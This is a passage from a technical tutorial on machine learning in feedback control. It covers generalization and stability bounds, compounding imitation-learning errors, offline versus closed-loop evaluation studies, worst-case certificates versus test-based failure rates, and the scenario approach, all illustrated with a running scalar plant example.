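Suppose the thermostat owner's model multiplies the measured temperature by 0.9, and its predictions are off by 0.3 degrees on average. She then installs a new thermometer whose readings differ from the old one's by 0.5 degrees on average. The new thermometer doesn't affect the temperature an hour later for any given heater setting, so only the model's input changes. The model's predictions are now off by at most 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75 degrees on average.

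The Wasserstein bound allows some examples to move a long way if others hardly move, whereas adversarial risk limits the change to each example separately. With r = 0.05, 5% of the examples can move a distance of 1 if the rest do not move. The bound also requires a finite Λ, which rules out zero-one loss, and a value for r, which cannot be calculated without some information about Q. In a feedback loop, r also depends on the model.

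### Similar examples with similar losses

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, use sensitivity to bound the generalization gap, the difference between expected risk and average training loss. Before seeing the training data, one divides all possible examples, including their labels, into K groups. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, for every training example, any other example in the same group has a loss within ε of it. Suppose also that the N training examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest and that the loss lies between 0 and M. Then, except with probability p,

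|R(g) − R̂(g)| ≤ ε + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/p))/N).

The term ε covers differences within a group, and the square root covers the chance that the training set contains too many examples from some groups and too few from others. If the loss has Lipschitz constant Λ, meaning that it changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, and no group is wider than D, then ε is at most ΛD.

Suppose each example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and one of two labels. Dividing the inputs into squares with sides of 0.1 gives 100 regions, and pairing each region with each label gives 200 groups. If every training example is at least 0.15 from the boundary where the classifier changes its answer, the classifier gives the same answer for every input in that example's square, so ε is zero for zero-one loss. With 100,000 training examples and p = 5%, the gap is at most 5.3 percentage points. Six inputs would give two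 million groups, and the same bound would require almost a billion examples, even if the groups were still narrow enough. Such a grid gives no useful bound for photographs with thousands of pixels.

Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of this robustness is necessary and sufficient for the gap to vanish as the training set grows. They have a version for examples from certain Markov chains, which are random sequences where each value depends only on the one before. Such examples are closer to a recording of a control loop than independent draws are. Neither robustness in their sense nor a small gap implies accuracy.

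### A replaced training example as a disturbance

Xu and Mannor compare one trained model's losses on two similar examples. Algorithmic stability instead measures how much the loss differs between two models trained on almost the same data. A learning algorithm has uniform stability η if replacing any one training example changes the trained model's loss on any example by at most η. Fabiani treats the replacement as a disturbance and bounds η with a gain.

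The running example's loop appears in a very simple training problem. Suppose the model is a single number, an estimate of the mean of N measurements between 0 and 1. Gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the training loss, moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the training average at each step (for half the squared loss and a step size of 0.1). Now replace one measurement and train again from the same starting value. The difference d between the two estimates satisfies

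d(t+1) = 0.9 d(t) + w,

where w is a tenth of the change in the training average, so it is at most 0.1/N. This loop has a gain of 10, so the estimates never differ by more than 10 × 0.1/N = 1/N. If the loss is the absolute error, η is therefore at most 1/N.

Fabiani's general bound is a product of three factors:

η ≤ κ × ζ × G.

Here κ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and ζ is the largest change that replacing one example can make to the function learned or computed from the data, such as the average gradient. G measures how much the training dynamics or the control loop amplifies that change, and solving a semidefinite program gives a bound on G. In the example, κ = 1, ζ = 1/N and G = 1.

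A known theorem then turns η into a bound on the generalization gap. Except with probability p,

R(g) − R̂(g) ≤ η + (Nη + M) √(2 ln(1/p)/N).

With 10,000 measurements, η = 1/N, M = 1 and p = 5%, the gap is at most 0.049. This bound vanishes as N grows only if η falls faster than 1/√N. The factor ζ falls as 1/N for averages and for several common learning methods. But if old disturbances did not fade under the training dynamics, their effects would add up and G would grow with the length of training.

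The gain also helps compare training methods. Momentum methods add a fraction of the previous step to the next one, which often speeds up training. In Fabiani's calculations, the bound on G rose sharply when this fraction was large, and some settings that converged faster had much larger bounds. Momentum methods can have a finite gain even if the distance between the two runs sometimes grows between steps, so an argument that requires the distance to shrink at every step would not cover them.

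These results assume independent training examples and a bounded loss with a finite Lipschitz constant. The system must consist of a linear part and a learned or data-dependent function that satisfies an incremental quadratic constraint. ζ must also hold for every input that the runs can reach. Fabiani also applies the framework to a controller learned from an operator's corrections. In simulations, replacing one training example changed the final state by an amount that fell roughly as 1/N.

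A learning algorithm that returns the same constant-output network for any training data has η = 0. With 10,000 independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the network's gap is at most 0.025 with 95% probability, but the network cannot stabilize the plant with a = 1.1.

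## Why low test error does not ensure that a loop works

Suppose an engineer has to control the running plant, x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), without knowing that a = 1.1 and b = 1. In each one-step experiment, she starts the plant at a random state, applies a small random input and records the next state. The starting states and inputs are independent, with variances 1 and 0.01, and the disturbances have variance 1. Three colleagues each run 400 such experiments, fit a model to their own data and score it on the same large test set.

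Model A has a = 1.15 and b = 1. Apart from the disturbance, its predictions are off by 0.05 times the state, and the average square of this error is 0.0025. Model B has a = 1.1 and b = 0.5, so its predictions are off by half the input, and the average square is again 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. Model C has a = 1.1 and b = 1.5, so its predictions are also off by half the input. All three models have a test error of 1.0025, while the true equation has a test error of 1, the lowest possible.

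Each colleague then chooses k = a/b, which according to the model brings the state to zero in one step.

| Model | a | b | Test error beyond the disturbance | k | True closed-loop factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 | 1 | 0.0025 | 1.15 | −0.05 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 2.2 | −1.1 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.0025 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

A's controller is nearly perfect and C's is acceptable. With B's controller, the state grows by 10% each step, as fast as with no control.

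The test inputs had a standard deviation of 0.1, so a model could get b badly wrong and still have a low test error. B's controller uses inputs 2.2 times the size of the state, which puts B's predictions off by 1.1 times the state. The average square of that error is 1.21, 484 times its value in the test. A's predictions are off by 0.05 times the state whatever the input. C's error in b is the same size as B's but has the opposite sign, so its controller is only too gentle. Squaring the errors removes the sign, which here determines whether the loop is slow or unstable.

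How accurate the model has to be also depends on the engineer's goal for the controller. If she had aimed for a closed-loop factor of 0.9 instead of zero, model B would have given k = 0.4 and a true factor of 0.7. B is good enough for any target between 0.05 and 1.

### Identification for control

Engineers who fit a model in order to design a controller try to choose the data, and judge the fit, with that controller in mind. This practice is called identification for control, and a short calculation shows why it helps. Write â and b̂ for a model's values of a and b. If the input is u = −k x, the model's prediction of the next state is off by

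[(a − bk) − (â − b̂k)] x,

apart from the disturbance. The bracket is the true closed-loop factor minus the factor that the model predicts. If the test experiments use the inputs that the controller would choose, the excess test error divided by the variance of the state is therefore the square of the error in the closed-loop factor. For model A and k = 1.15 this is 0.0025, so the true factor is within 0.05 of zero and the loop is stable. For model B and k = 2.2 it is 1.21, so the true factor is 1.1 away from zero and the loop is unstable. The engineer can find this out safely, because each experiment lasts only one step.

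Such a test covers only the controller that chose the inputs. Suppose the engineer instead has recordings of the plant under k = 0.2, where the input is always −0.2 times the state. A model with a = 0.9 and b = 0 then predicts this loop as well as the true equation does, but it wrongly implies that the plant is stable by itself and that the input has no effect. If she believed it and switched the controller off, the state would start to grow. To estimate a and b separately, she has to add a known random signal to the input while she records.

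Data recorded from a loop can also bias the fit. If disturbances persist from one step to the next, the inputs that the controller chooses in response are correlated with later disturbances, and a learner may confuse the effects of the two. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* calls the result closed-loop identification error. The paper also describes an "Identifiability Trap", in which a well-regulated plant hardly moves, so it supplies little data for improving the model.

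The engineer can also estimate how wrong the model may be and design for that. With 400 experiments, the standard error of a least-squares estimate is 0.05 for a and 0.5 for b, so each of the three models is off by exactly one standard error. B's owner could have calculated a 95% range for b of about −0.5 to 1.5. This range includes zero, where the input has no effect and no controller can stabilise an unstable plant. A robust design would therefore have failed, and he would have known to collect more data. With inputs of variance 1 instead of 0.01, the standard error of b falls to 0.05, and k = 1.1 works across the whole of the new, narrower range. *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems* (Dean, 2021) shows that, for the linear quadratic regulator, least-squares estimation followed by robust design guarantees safety and limits the extra cost.

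### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

In the example with three models, the controller changed which inputs went with each state. A learned policy also affects which states it receives. Researchers usually study this effect in imitation learning, where the policy copies an expert operator. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form, fits the policy to the operator's recorded inputs, so the test error is an average over states that the operator visited.

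An early bound on the damage assumes a finite choice of actions, such as left or right. Suppose that on the operator's states, the copy chooses a different action with probability ε at each step, that a run has H steps, and that no step can cost more than 1. Until its first mistake, the copy visits the same states as the operator. After a mistake at step t, it may be in a state that no recording contains, and at worst all the H − t + 1 remaining steps go wrong. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

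ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε H(H + 1)/2.

For ε = 0.001, the bound is 5 steps' worth of cost when H is 100 and 20 when H is 200. On a recording, the same copy would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell published a bound that grows with the square of the horizon. DAgger, a well-known remedy, lets the copy drive, has the operator say what she would have done in the states it reached, and adds her answers to the training data.

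The argument gives no useful bound for continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a motor voltage, because a copy almost never matches a continuous quantity exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a learner that sees n exact samples of a function with Lipschitz constant 1. Its typical error can be as small as 1/n, but the worst-case probability that it is wrong by some amount is still 1. With ε = 1, the bound above exceeds the largest possible cost. A useful bound for continuous actions has to account for the effect of small mistakes, which depends on the stability of the loop.

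### Exponential error in a stable plant

One might hope that mistakes fade if the plant is stable enough. Simchowitz and colleagues use a very strong form of stability, in which the difference between any two runs satisfies

|x(t+1) − x′(t+1)| ≤ C ρ^t |x(1) − x′(1)| + the sum over steps s up to t of C ρ^(t−s) |u(s) − u′(s)|,

with C at least 1 and ρ between 0 and 1. This gives the plant a finite incremental gain and also makes the effect of every past difference shrink at a fixed rate. The authors assume it both for the plant alone and for the plant with the operator's policy. They further assume that the plant and the policy are smooth and not random.

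Even under these assumptions, a copy of the operator can destabilise the plant. Take two plants that differ in the sign of the input's effect:

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u(t) and x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) − u(t).

Both plants are stable without control. Using u = −0.6x on one plant and u = 0.6x on the other gives each loop a closed-loop factor of 0.2. Swapping the controllers raises both factors to 1.4, which makes the loops unstable. A learner who does not know which plant it will control therefore needs recordings that reveal the sign of the input's effect.

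Simchowitz and colleagues construct hard problems in which two different plants produce similar recordings, because the operator keeps the state at zero in the direction where the plants differ. A policy that does nothing would be safe on either plant, but the problems are designed so that such a policy imitates the operator badly. A smooth policy that imitates the operator well makes the loop unstable on one of the two plants.

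Their main theorem compares two quantities. With n recorded runs, some learner achieves an offline error of at most a constant times ε_n, where ε_n shrinks as a power of n. But for every learner that returns a simple policy, there is a problem in the family for which the expected extra cost in the loop is at least a constant times

min{1.05^H ε_n, 1/(M L²)},

where L limits the policy's slope and M its curvature. The factor 1.05^H is 11 for a run of 50 steps, 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200 steps. The second term caps the bound, and the cap is lower for policies that may be steep or sharply curved.

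A policy is simple here if it responds only to the current state, its average response is smooth, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. The theorem does not depend on how the learner finds the policy, so it covers both behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which uses the costs as well as the recordings. It does not cover learners that can experiment on the plant. This construction can fail for policies with memory, with jumps, or with randomness that varies with the state. For plants that are unstable without control, exponential growth has been proved for every kind of policy that uses the operator's recordings alone.

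The theorem establishes that hard problems exist, but not how common they are. In the one-number running example, two noise-free points from the operator's record determine k exactly. The same paper proves that plain behaviour cloning limits the compounding of errors if the recordings spread widely enough over the states. The difficulty also disappears if the learner is given the plant's equations, since it can then consider only policies that stabilise the plant. However, on a simulated plant from the hard family, random inputs started with larger errors than the learned policies and ended with smaller ones, because the plant was stable and the errors from random inputs did not accumulate.

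The paper contrasts this with discrete actions, such as a language model's words, for which errors grow at most polynomially under suitable conditions. A later section discusses whether this is enough for low test error to ensure that a language-model agent works.

### Action chunking and noisy demonstrations

Robot engineers had already found practical ways round some of these problems. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains two of these practices in terms of stability. Two of the three researchers who proved the lower bound also worked on this paper.

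In action chunking, the policy looks at the state, predicts the next several actions and carries them all out before it looks again. One can see the effect on the plant x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u(t), with a policy that mistakes the sign of the input. Used at every step, u = 0.6x gives the factor 1.4. Now let the policy plan ahead with its mistaken model, in which the state shrinks to a fifth at each step. Its planned inputs are 0.6x, 0.12x, 0.024x and so on. After a chunk of ℓ steps, the real plant has multiplied the state by

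2 × 0.8^ℓ − 0.2^ℓ.

This is 1.24 for chunks of two steps, 1.02 for three, 0.82 for four and 0.34 for eight. With chunks of four or more steps, the loop is stable even though the policy is still wrong about the plant. The planned inputs fade, and the plant, which is stable on its own, then reduces the state before the policy responds to it again.

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that long enough chunks make the real loop stable if the plant is stable in the sense above and the policy would stabilise the plant it implicitly assumes. The squared error of the run, with each step's contribution capped, is then at most a constant times the squared offline error, and the constant does not grow with the length of the run. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the plant's stability constants. The robot must carry out the whole chunk, because the lower bound still applies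 if the policy predicts eight actions and the robot uses only the first.

The robot cannot respond to disturbances until a chunk ends, so longer chunks delay its response. They are also unreliable for a plant like the running example, with a = 1.1, because any deviation from the plan grows by 10% a step until the policy receives a new observation. Many robot arms do meet the condition, because the learned policy only chooses positions for the hand, and a fast conventional controller moves the arm there.

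For unstable plants the learner needs different recordings. In noise injection, a computer adds small random inputs to the operator's while she works, but records her intended input as the label. Without noise or disturbances, an operator who uses k = 0.2 on the running plant soon brings the state to zero, and the rest of the recording contains no corrections to learn from. Independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 keeps the state moving with a standard deviation of about 0.23 (calculated from the loop's H2 norm), so the recording continues to show how she corrects errors. When there are many state variables, the noise moves the state furthest in the directions in which the operator's loop amplifies errors most. A copy's errors would also do the most harm in these directions.

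Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping some recordings free of noise. On a nonlinear plant, noise shifts the average path and spreads the runs around it, so a policy that learns only from noisy runs may never match the noise-free path. The method assumes that the plant is stable under the operator's control and that both the plant and the operator's policy are smooth. It needs one round of data collection, whereas DAgger needs several, and it performed about as well as such repeated methods on a simulated running robot. It still requires adding noise to a machine that may be unstable, which is easier to accept in a simulator than on an aircraft.

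### Offline and closed-loop scores compared

Several experiments published in 2026 measured both kinds of error for the same learned components, all of them in simulation.

*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* tests a network on the plant x(t+1) = 1.05 x(t) + 0.15 x(t)³ + u(t) + w(t). A conventional controller keeps the plant stable while it follows a small wave, and the network learns from 150 samples to cancel the remaining error. At that amplitude the cubic term is about 0.004, well below the noise, so the samples contain little information about it. The network then has to help the plant follow a much larger wave. The loop diverged in 64 of 100 runs. In the other 36, the network's mean squared error on the calibration data was 0.0001, and the loop's mean squared tracking error was 0.12, against 0.20 for the conventional controller alone. Averaging only over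 the runs that finished would therefore make the network look helpful. A version that kept learning slowly during operation reduced the error to 0.004. But the larger wave would have taken the plant to new states with any controller, so the experiment does not isolate the shift that the network itself caused.

In *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, Raghavan and Singh (2026) make a more direct comparison, using a wheeled robot that follows a figure-of-eight path. The robot steers by an estimate of its own position, which it gets from its wheels, a gyroscope and occasional sightings of landmarks. They test six observers, the programs that compute this estimate. One only adds up the wheel movements, one is an extended Kalman filter, and four are networks that correct one or the other. They ran all six under 24 sensing conditions, with more or less noise, fewer landmarks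 or longer periods without any.

Each observer received two offline scores, one from replay and one from rollouts. In replay, the observer processes a recorded drive, including the landmark sightings. In a rollout, it starts from a point in the recording and continues without landmarks. The third measure was the robot's distance from the path when the observer steered it. The table shows how well the offline scores ranked the observers by tracking accuracy, and how much accuracy an engineer would lose by picking the observer with the best offline score.

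| Offline test | Rank correlation with closed-loop error | Conditions with a wrong pick | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with landmarks | 0.92 | 5 of 24 | 0.5 cm |
| Rollout of 2 seconds without landmarks | 0.77 | 18 of 24 | 2.7 cm |
| Rollout of 8 seconds without landmarks | 0.32 | 24 of 24 | 76 cm |

Even the 8-second rollout had a correlation of 0.90 when landmarks were available at every step, so the rollout's length was not the main problem. In the loop the robot keeps seeing landmarks, so an observer that drifts quickly but corrects itself well may steer better than one that drifts slowly. Replay's wrong picks did little harm because the observers it mixed up were almost equally good.

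How informative an offline score is also depends on the controller, so it would be premature to conclude that replay is the right test. Raghavan and Singh repeated the comparison with the same observers but a controller that follows the path on a fixed timetable. Replay picked the wrong observer in 18 of 24 conditions, and the 2-second rollout did so in 15. The average loss was 3.5 centimetres for replay and 2.2 for the rollout.

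Another test shows part of the reason. The controller received artificial position errors with the same root-mean-square size, 30 centimetres, but different patterns over time. A rapidly alternating error led to a tracking error of 25 centimetres, because the controller partly averaged it out, while a lasting displacement led to a tracking error of 64 centimetres. An error in heading alone led to a tracking error of 29 centimetres.

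Niu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation*, compare five networks that imitate an expert controller with information the networks lack. The plant is

rate of change of x₁ = a x₂ + d

rate of change of x₂ = u,

and the expert knows both the strength a and the disturbance d. The networks receive only the measurements and the reference. Two of them predict the expert's input directly. The other three estimate only 1/a from recent measurements, and a fixed formula turns the estimate into an input.

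| Network | Normalised error in the input, offline | Result in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, current measurement only | 0.396 | Fails in 4 of 4 trials |
| Direct, with recent history | 0.345 | Fails in 4 of 4 trials |
| Estimates 1/a, all examples weighted equally | 0.205 | Tracking error 0.0110 |
| Estimates 1/a, learned from the expert's inputs | 0.175 | Tracking error 0.0116 |
| Estimates 1/a, important examples weighted more | 0.161 | Tracking error 0.0128 |

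Among the three networks that estimate 1/a, offline error falls by about a fifth down the table, while tracking error rises by a sixth. But the two networks that fail have the largest offline errors, so rejecting the networks with the worst offline scores would have removed both failures. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a lower offline error need not mean better control than that offline error is useless. Three networks are too few to show that tracking error generally rises as offline error falls.

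Two plants with different a and d can produce the same current measurement but need different inputs, a problem that more training of the direct networks cannot solve. Giving the network the history helps, but it still has to learn the whole feedback law. In the other design, the effect of an error in the estimate of 1/a is proportional to how far the loop is from where it should be. Niu and colleagues also prove that the loop is stable as long as this estimate stays between 0.1 and 4 times the true value, provided that a and d are constant and the motor does not reach its limit. Because this range is so wide, the remaining differences in offline error have little effect on stability.

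### The policy that looked most robust

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained simulated robot arms to imitate people who picked up a can or fitted a nut. During training he added noise to the reading of the object's position, a common way to make a policy less sensitive to bad readings. He then moved the reading slightly in recorded situations and measured how much the policy's action changed, relative to that of a policy trained without noise. This ratio, α, follows the formula

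α = V/(V + s²),

where s is the standard deviation of the training noise. V is the error variance of a second source of information that the policy has learned to use. People steer the arm towards the object, so in the recordings the arm's own position gives away where the object is. For one type of network on the can task, the error of this guess was about 7 millimetres. With noise of 12 millimetres, α is therefore 49/(49 + 144), or about 0.25, and three-quarters of a reading error seems to disappear.

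In the loop, the policy moves the arm itself. If the reading is persistently off by 10 millimetres, the arm drifts towards the wrong place, and its position then supports the wrong reading. Until the arm touches something, the situation is exactly the same as if the can were 10 millimetres away from its true position. In all 15 policies that passed the checks Malili had set in advance, the sensitivity to a lasting offset in the loop was higher than α. He had predicted that all of them would follow the offset fully, but only 8 did.

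The method that failed to protect the policy in the loop also had a drawback. The table shows how often a diffusion policy picked up the can when all readings were perfect. This type of policy generates its actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers.

| Training noise | Open-loop sensitivity α | Success with perfect readings | Success predicted from α |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | – |
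| 6 mm | 0.53 | 88% | – |
| 9 mm | 0.35 | 76% | 76% |
| 12 mm | 0.25 | 65% | – |
| 18 mm | 0.14 | 38% | 40% |
| 24 mm | 0.09 | 22% | – |

The policy least sensitive to reading errors in open loop was the least successful in closed loop. Even with 12 millimetres of noise added to the readings during the runs, none of the noise-trained diffusion policies did better on average than the one trained on clean readings. Similarly, the constant network in the previous section was perfectly insensitive, but this did not help it stabilise anything.

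The open-loop measurement was still informative. Malili drew a curve of success against α through the four noise levels he had already tried, trained new policies at 9 and 18 millimetres, and predicted their success rates before running them. Both predictions were within 3 percentage points. He needed closed-loop runs to learn that low sensitivity went with low success in these policies, but after that he could predict how new ones would do from an open-loop test alone.

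The result is narrow because the experiment used two policies per noise level, and the relation between α and success was weak for a simpler type of network. A curve drawn against the training noise itself would have predicted the new results equally well, so the experiment does not show that low sensitivity caused the failures.

### When offline error predicts performance

Small offline errors do lead to small errors in operation if the loop that contains the learned policy is incrementally stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when this loop has the exponential form of stability defined above, the extra cost is at most

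(C/(1 − ρ)) × (2 + L) × (the offline error added up over the run),

where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant and each step's cost changes no faster than the state and the input do. Suppose the operator of the running plant uses k = 0.2 and a copy uses k = 0.19. The copy's loop has C = 1 and ρ = 0.91, so the multiplier is about 24, however long the run. For a copy with k = 0.11 it is 211, and for one with k = 0.09 the loop is unstable and there is no bound. The copy's offline error rises steadily as k falls, with no sign of the point at which the guarantee disappears.

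This bound requires stability, which an offline score alone cannot establish. An engineer who knows the plant well enough can prove stability with a certificate like those in the previous section, or choose a design that tolerates large errors in the learned part, as Niu and colleagues do.

It also matters whether the offline error is a maximum or an average. Dean studies loops in which a learned function estimates part of the state from a camera image, and notes that a lane detector that works well on average may still misread one image and cause a crash. In the running loop with k = 0.2, an error in the measured state is multiplied by 0.2 before it reaches the plant, and the loop can then amplify the result tenfold. If the error never exceeds 0.1, it can move the state by at most 0.2. If the error is only 0.1 on average, it may be 10 in one image out of 100 and zero in the rest. A single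 such image moves the state by 2, and a long run of them, say in fog, moves it towards 20. Dean shows that a camera-based loop can have good guarantees if the controller allows for errors of a known size or if the training data cover the relevant states densely enough.

An engineer who only wants to choose between candidates may not need a bound. If she has already run similar components on the same plant, she can check how well their offline scores matched their results there and use that relation to judge the next candidate, as Malili did. She would have to check again after changing the controller, because in Raghavan and Singh's study that change alone raised the number of wrong picks from 5 to 18.

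## What a worst-case proof and a test set can each guarantee

Suppose a factory builds thousands of copies of the running plant, x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and wants to ship each one with the controller k = 0.2. The copies differ slightly in a, and the loop is unstable in any copy whose a is above 1.2. An engineer could support the controller with either of two claims:

- a certificate: for every a from 1.05 to 1.15, the loop is stable and its gain from disturbance to state is at most 20
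- a test result: with 95% confidence, the loop is unstable in fewer than 0.1% of the copies that the factory builds

An engineer proves the certificate with algebra, without running any copies. To get the test result, she runs 3,000 randomly chosen copies and finds no unstable loop.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

The usual margin of error for a test score does not work when there are no failures, but a direct calculation can replace it. If a share p of all copies fail, the chance that n independently chosen copies all pass is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that chance is just under 5%. A factory with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would therefore pass the test less than 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for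 medical reviewers, recommends this rule for samples of more than 30 patients in which nobody had the side effect being studied.

Demanding much greater confidence raises the limit only modestly. Cutting the chance of being misled from one in twenty to one in a million changes the 3 in the rule to 13.8, so the limit for 3,000 clean trials rises from 0.1% to 0.46%. Low failure rates are harder to establish, because the number of trials needed grows in proportion to 1/p. Recht (2020), in *What We've Learned to Control*, points out that 88.5% accuracy on ImageNet does not show how to reach failure rates of about one in a billion. Supporting such a rate by testing alone would take three billion clean trials. If each took an hour, 1,000 machines running day and night would need about 340 years.

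The test result also doesn't show which copies fail. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every copy fails once in 1,000 runs, or that one copy in 1,000 fails every time. In the factory, the same copies fail every time, so a customer whose copy has a = 1.25 gets an unstable loop every day and can't learn this from the test result. The certificate guarantees a stable loop for any a between 1.05 and 1.15, so if she can measure her copy's a, she can check whether the guarantee covers it.

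*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that zero observed events do not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm. The same questions matter for a control loop. A copy with a = 1.21 has a closed-loop factor of 1.01, so the effect of an early disturbance grows by only 64% in a trial of 50 steps, which an observer could easily mistake for ordinary noise. In 1,000 steps it grows about 21,000-fold.

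### What each claim assumes

| | Certificate | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Every plant in the set | A share of the cases from one source |
| Main assumption | The real plant is in the set | The test cases are independent draws from the conditions of use |
| What can break it | Wear, an effect missing from the model, a mistake in the proof | A change in the source, related test cases, tuning on the test set, failures that nobody notices |

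One of these claims can stop applying while the other still holds. Suppose that every copy has a = 1.1, but the sensor reports each measurement six steps late. The loop is then unstable, because its phase margin allows a delay of only five steps. The certificate is still a true theorem, but it applies only to plants without a delay. The 3,000 trials would have exposed the problem even if nobody had thought of delays, because the engineer used the real sensors. If the factory instead changes its supplier and the new copies all have a between 1.12 and 1.15, the certificate covers them, but the test result applies only to the old copies.

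A test result can still support a weaker claim after such a change. If no kind of copy becomes more than five times as common as before, the failure rate can rise at most fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%. This limit does not apply if the new supplier introduces a kind of copy the old production never contained.

Dependent trials weaken a test result here, as they did with the video frames. If the engineer had run 30 copies 100 times each, and whether a run failed depended only on the copy, the 95% limit would be 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

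When a learned component supplies the measurement, the certificate's main assumption also depends on data. Most control methods assume that errors in the estimated state follow a bell curve or stay below a known limit, and Recht notes that the errors of machine-learning systems do neither. With standard machine-learning analysis, proving a limit that holds everywhere would require dense samples of every situation the system might meet, which he considers impractical. A certificate for a camera-based loop may therefore have a correct proof but depend on an error limit estimated from a test set.

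### Is the worst-case bound the stronger claim?

A worst-case proof shows that a property holds for every plant in a set, but not that every plant that will occur is in that set. Both are needed for the common argument that a certificate is a stronger claim than a test result because it covers every case, while a test result allows some failures. If a share q of the factory's copies lie outside the set, the certificate limits the failure rate to q, not zero.

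To compare the two claims, suppose a follows a bell curve with mean 1.1 and standard deviation 0.02. About 1.2% of copies then fall outside the range from 1.05 to 1.15, so the certificate guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 1.2%, twelve times the limit from the 3,000 trials. The true rate is about one in 3.5 million, because a copy fails only if its a is more than five standard deviations above the mean.

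A wider certificate does much better, because the algebra works equally well for every a from 0 to 1.19 and only about 3.4 copies in a million lie outside that range. Matching this by testing would take nearly 900,000 trials without a failure. However, the estimate of 3.4 in a million depends on the far tail of the bell curve, and 3,000 measurements give very little information about that tail. If the engineer knows only the mean and the standard deviation, the share of copies above 1.19 could be nearly 5%.

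Within its set, the certificate holds for all time, even if an adversary chooses the plant and the disturbances, which no test result can guarantee. An adversary who can pick any copy with a between 1.05 and 1.15, and choose the disturbances as cleverly as he likes, cannot make the loop unstable. A failure rate below 0.1% gives no protection against someone who looks for the bad copies and uses only those. The certificate is therefore the stronger claim if there is a physical reason why the plant must stay in the set, but it may be the weaker one if someone chose the range because it made the proof work.

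### Is worst-case design too conservative?

The opposite complaint is that a controller designed for the worst case gives up performance to guard against cases that never happen. The objection is fair if the worst plant in the set determines the design, that plant cannot occur, and a controller designed for the remaining plants would perform noticeably better.

In the running example, suppose the gain from disturbance to state must stay below 15. For values of a up to 1.15, this requires a k of about 0.22, which raises the average cost on the nominal plant (the LQR cost from the section on optimal control) by 0.7% over the optimum. If the engineer extends the range to 1.3 to be safe, k has to be about 0.37 and the cost rises by 33%. If no copy has an a above 1.15, the objection to the second design is correct. The objection is weak against the first design, because that design raises the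 cost so little.

The usual reply is that the engineer should describe the uncertainty better instead of giving up the worst case. Suppose the state is a machine's speed relative to its target, and that the destabilising force and the motor both push on the same mass:

x(t+1) = x(t) + s (0.1 x(t) + u(t)),

where s is one divided by the mass and lies between 0.5 and 2. In the earlier notation, a = 1 + 0.1s lies between 1.05 and 1.2, and b = s lies between 0.5 and 2. An engineer who treats the two ranges as separate has to allow for a = 1.2 together with b = 0.5, and she needs a k above 0.4 to stabilise that plant. On the nominal machine, this costs at least 43% more than k = 0.2. But the machine would have to be light and heavy at once. With the true structure, k = 0.2 gives a closed-loop factor of 1 − 0.1s, which is between 0.8 and 0.95 for every possible mass. The frequency-dependent weights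 from the section on stability margins shrink the set in the same way.

Shrinking the set of plants risks excluding one that can occur. If wear can halve the motor's strength without changing the mass, then k = 0.2 gives a factor of exactly 1 for every mass, and the loop is no longer stable. The design required by the separate ranges remains stable in this case. An engineer needs a reason from physics or data to remove any plant from the set, and designs are conservative partly because engineers lack such reasons.

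### The scenario approach

An engineer who can sample the plants or conditions that her controller will meet can design for those samples instead of the whole set. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) describe this method in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*. The engineer draws N samples, called scenarios, and finds the best design that meets the requirement for all of them. The theory then gives an upper bound on the share of other cases in which the design violates the requirement.

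In the simplest case, the engineer chooses one number. She has N copies from the factory and wants the smallest k for which the gain is at most 15. Since a − k must not exceed 14/15, she sets k to the largest a in her sample minus 14/15. A new copy violates the requirement only if its a is larger than every a in the sample. For more than 1% of all copies to do so, none of the N samples can be from the top 1% of the factory's output by a, and the probability of that is at most 0.99^N. With 1,375 samples, this is one in a million. The same formula applies to a test with zero failures, although here the engineer used the samples to choose k, not to test it.

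With more numbers to choose, the design can adapt itself to more of the samples, and the engineer needs more of them. Let d be the number of decision variables, ε the share of violations she will accept and β the probability that the sample misleads her. N is large enough if an event of probability ε would occur fewer than d times in N trials with probability at most β. For 10 variables, 1% violation and one-in-a-million doubt, this gives about 3,260 samples. A simpler condition that is always sufficient is

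N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d),

which for the same numbers gives 200 × (13.8 + 10), or 4,764 samples. Reducing the doubt from one in a million to one in ten billion raises this only to 6,606, while halving ε doubles it.

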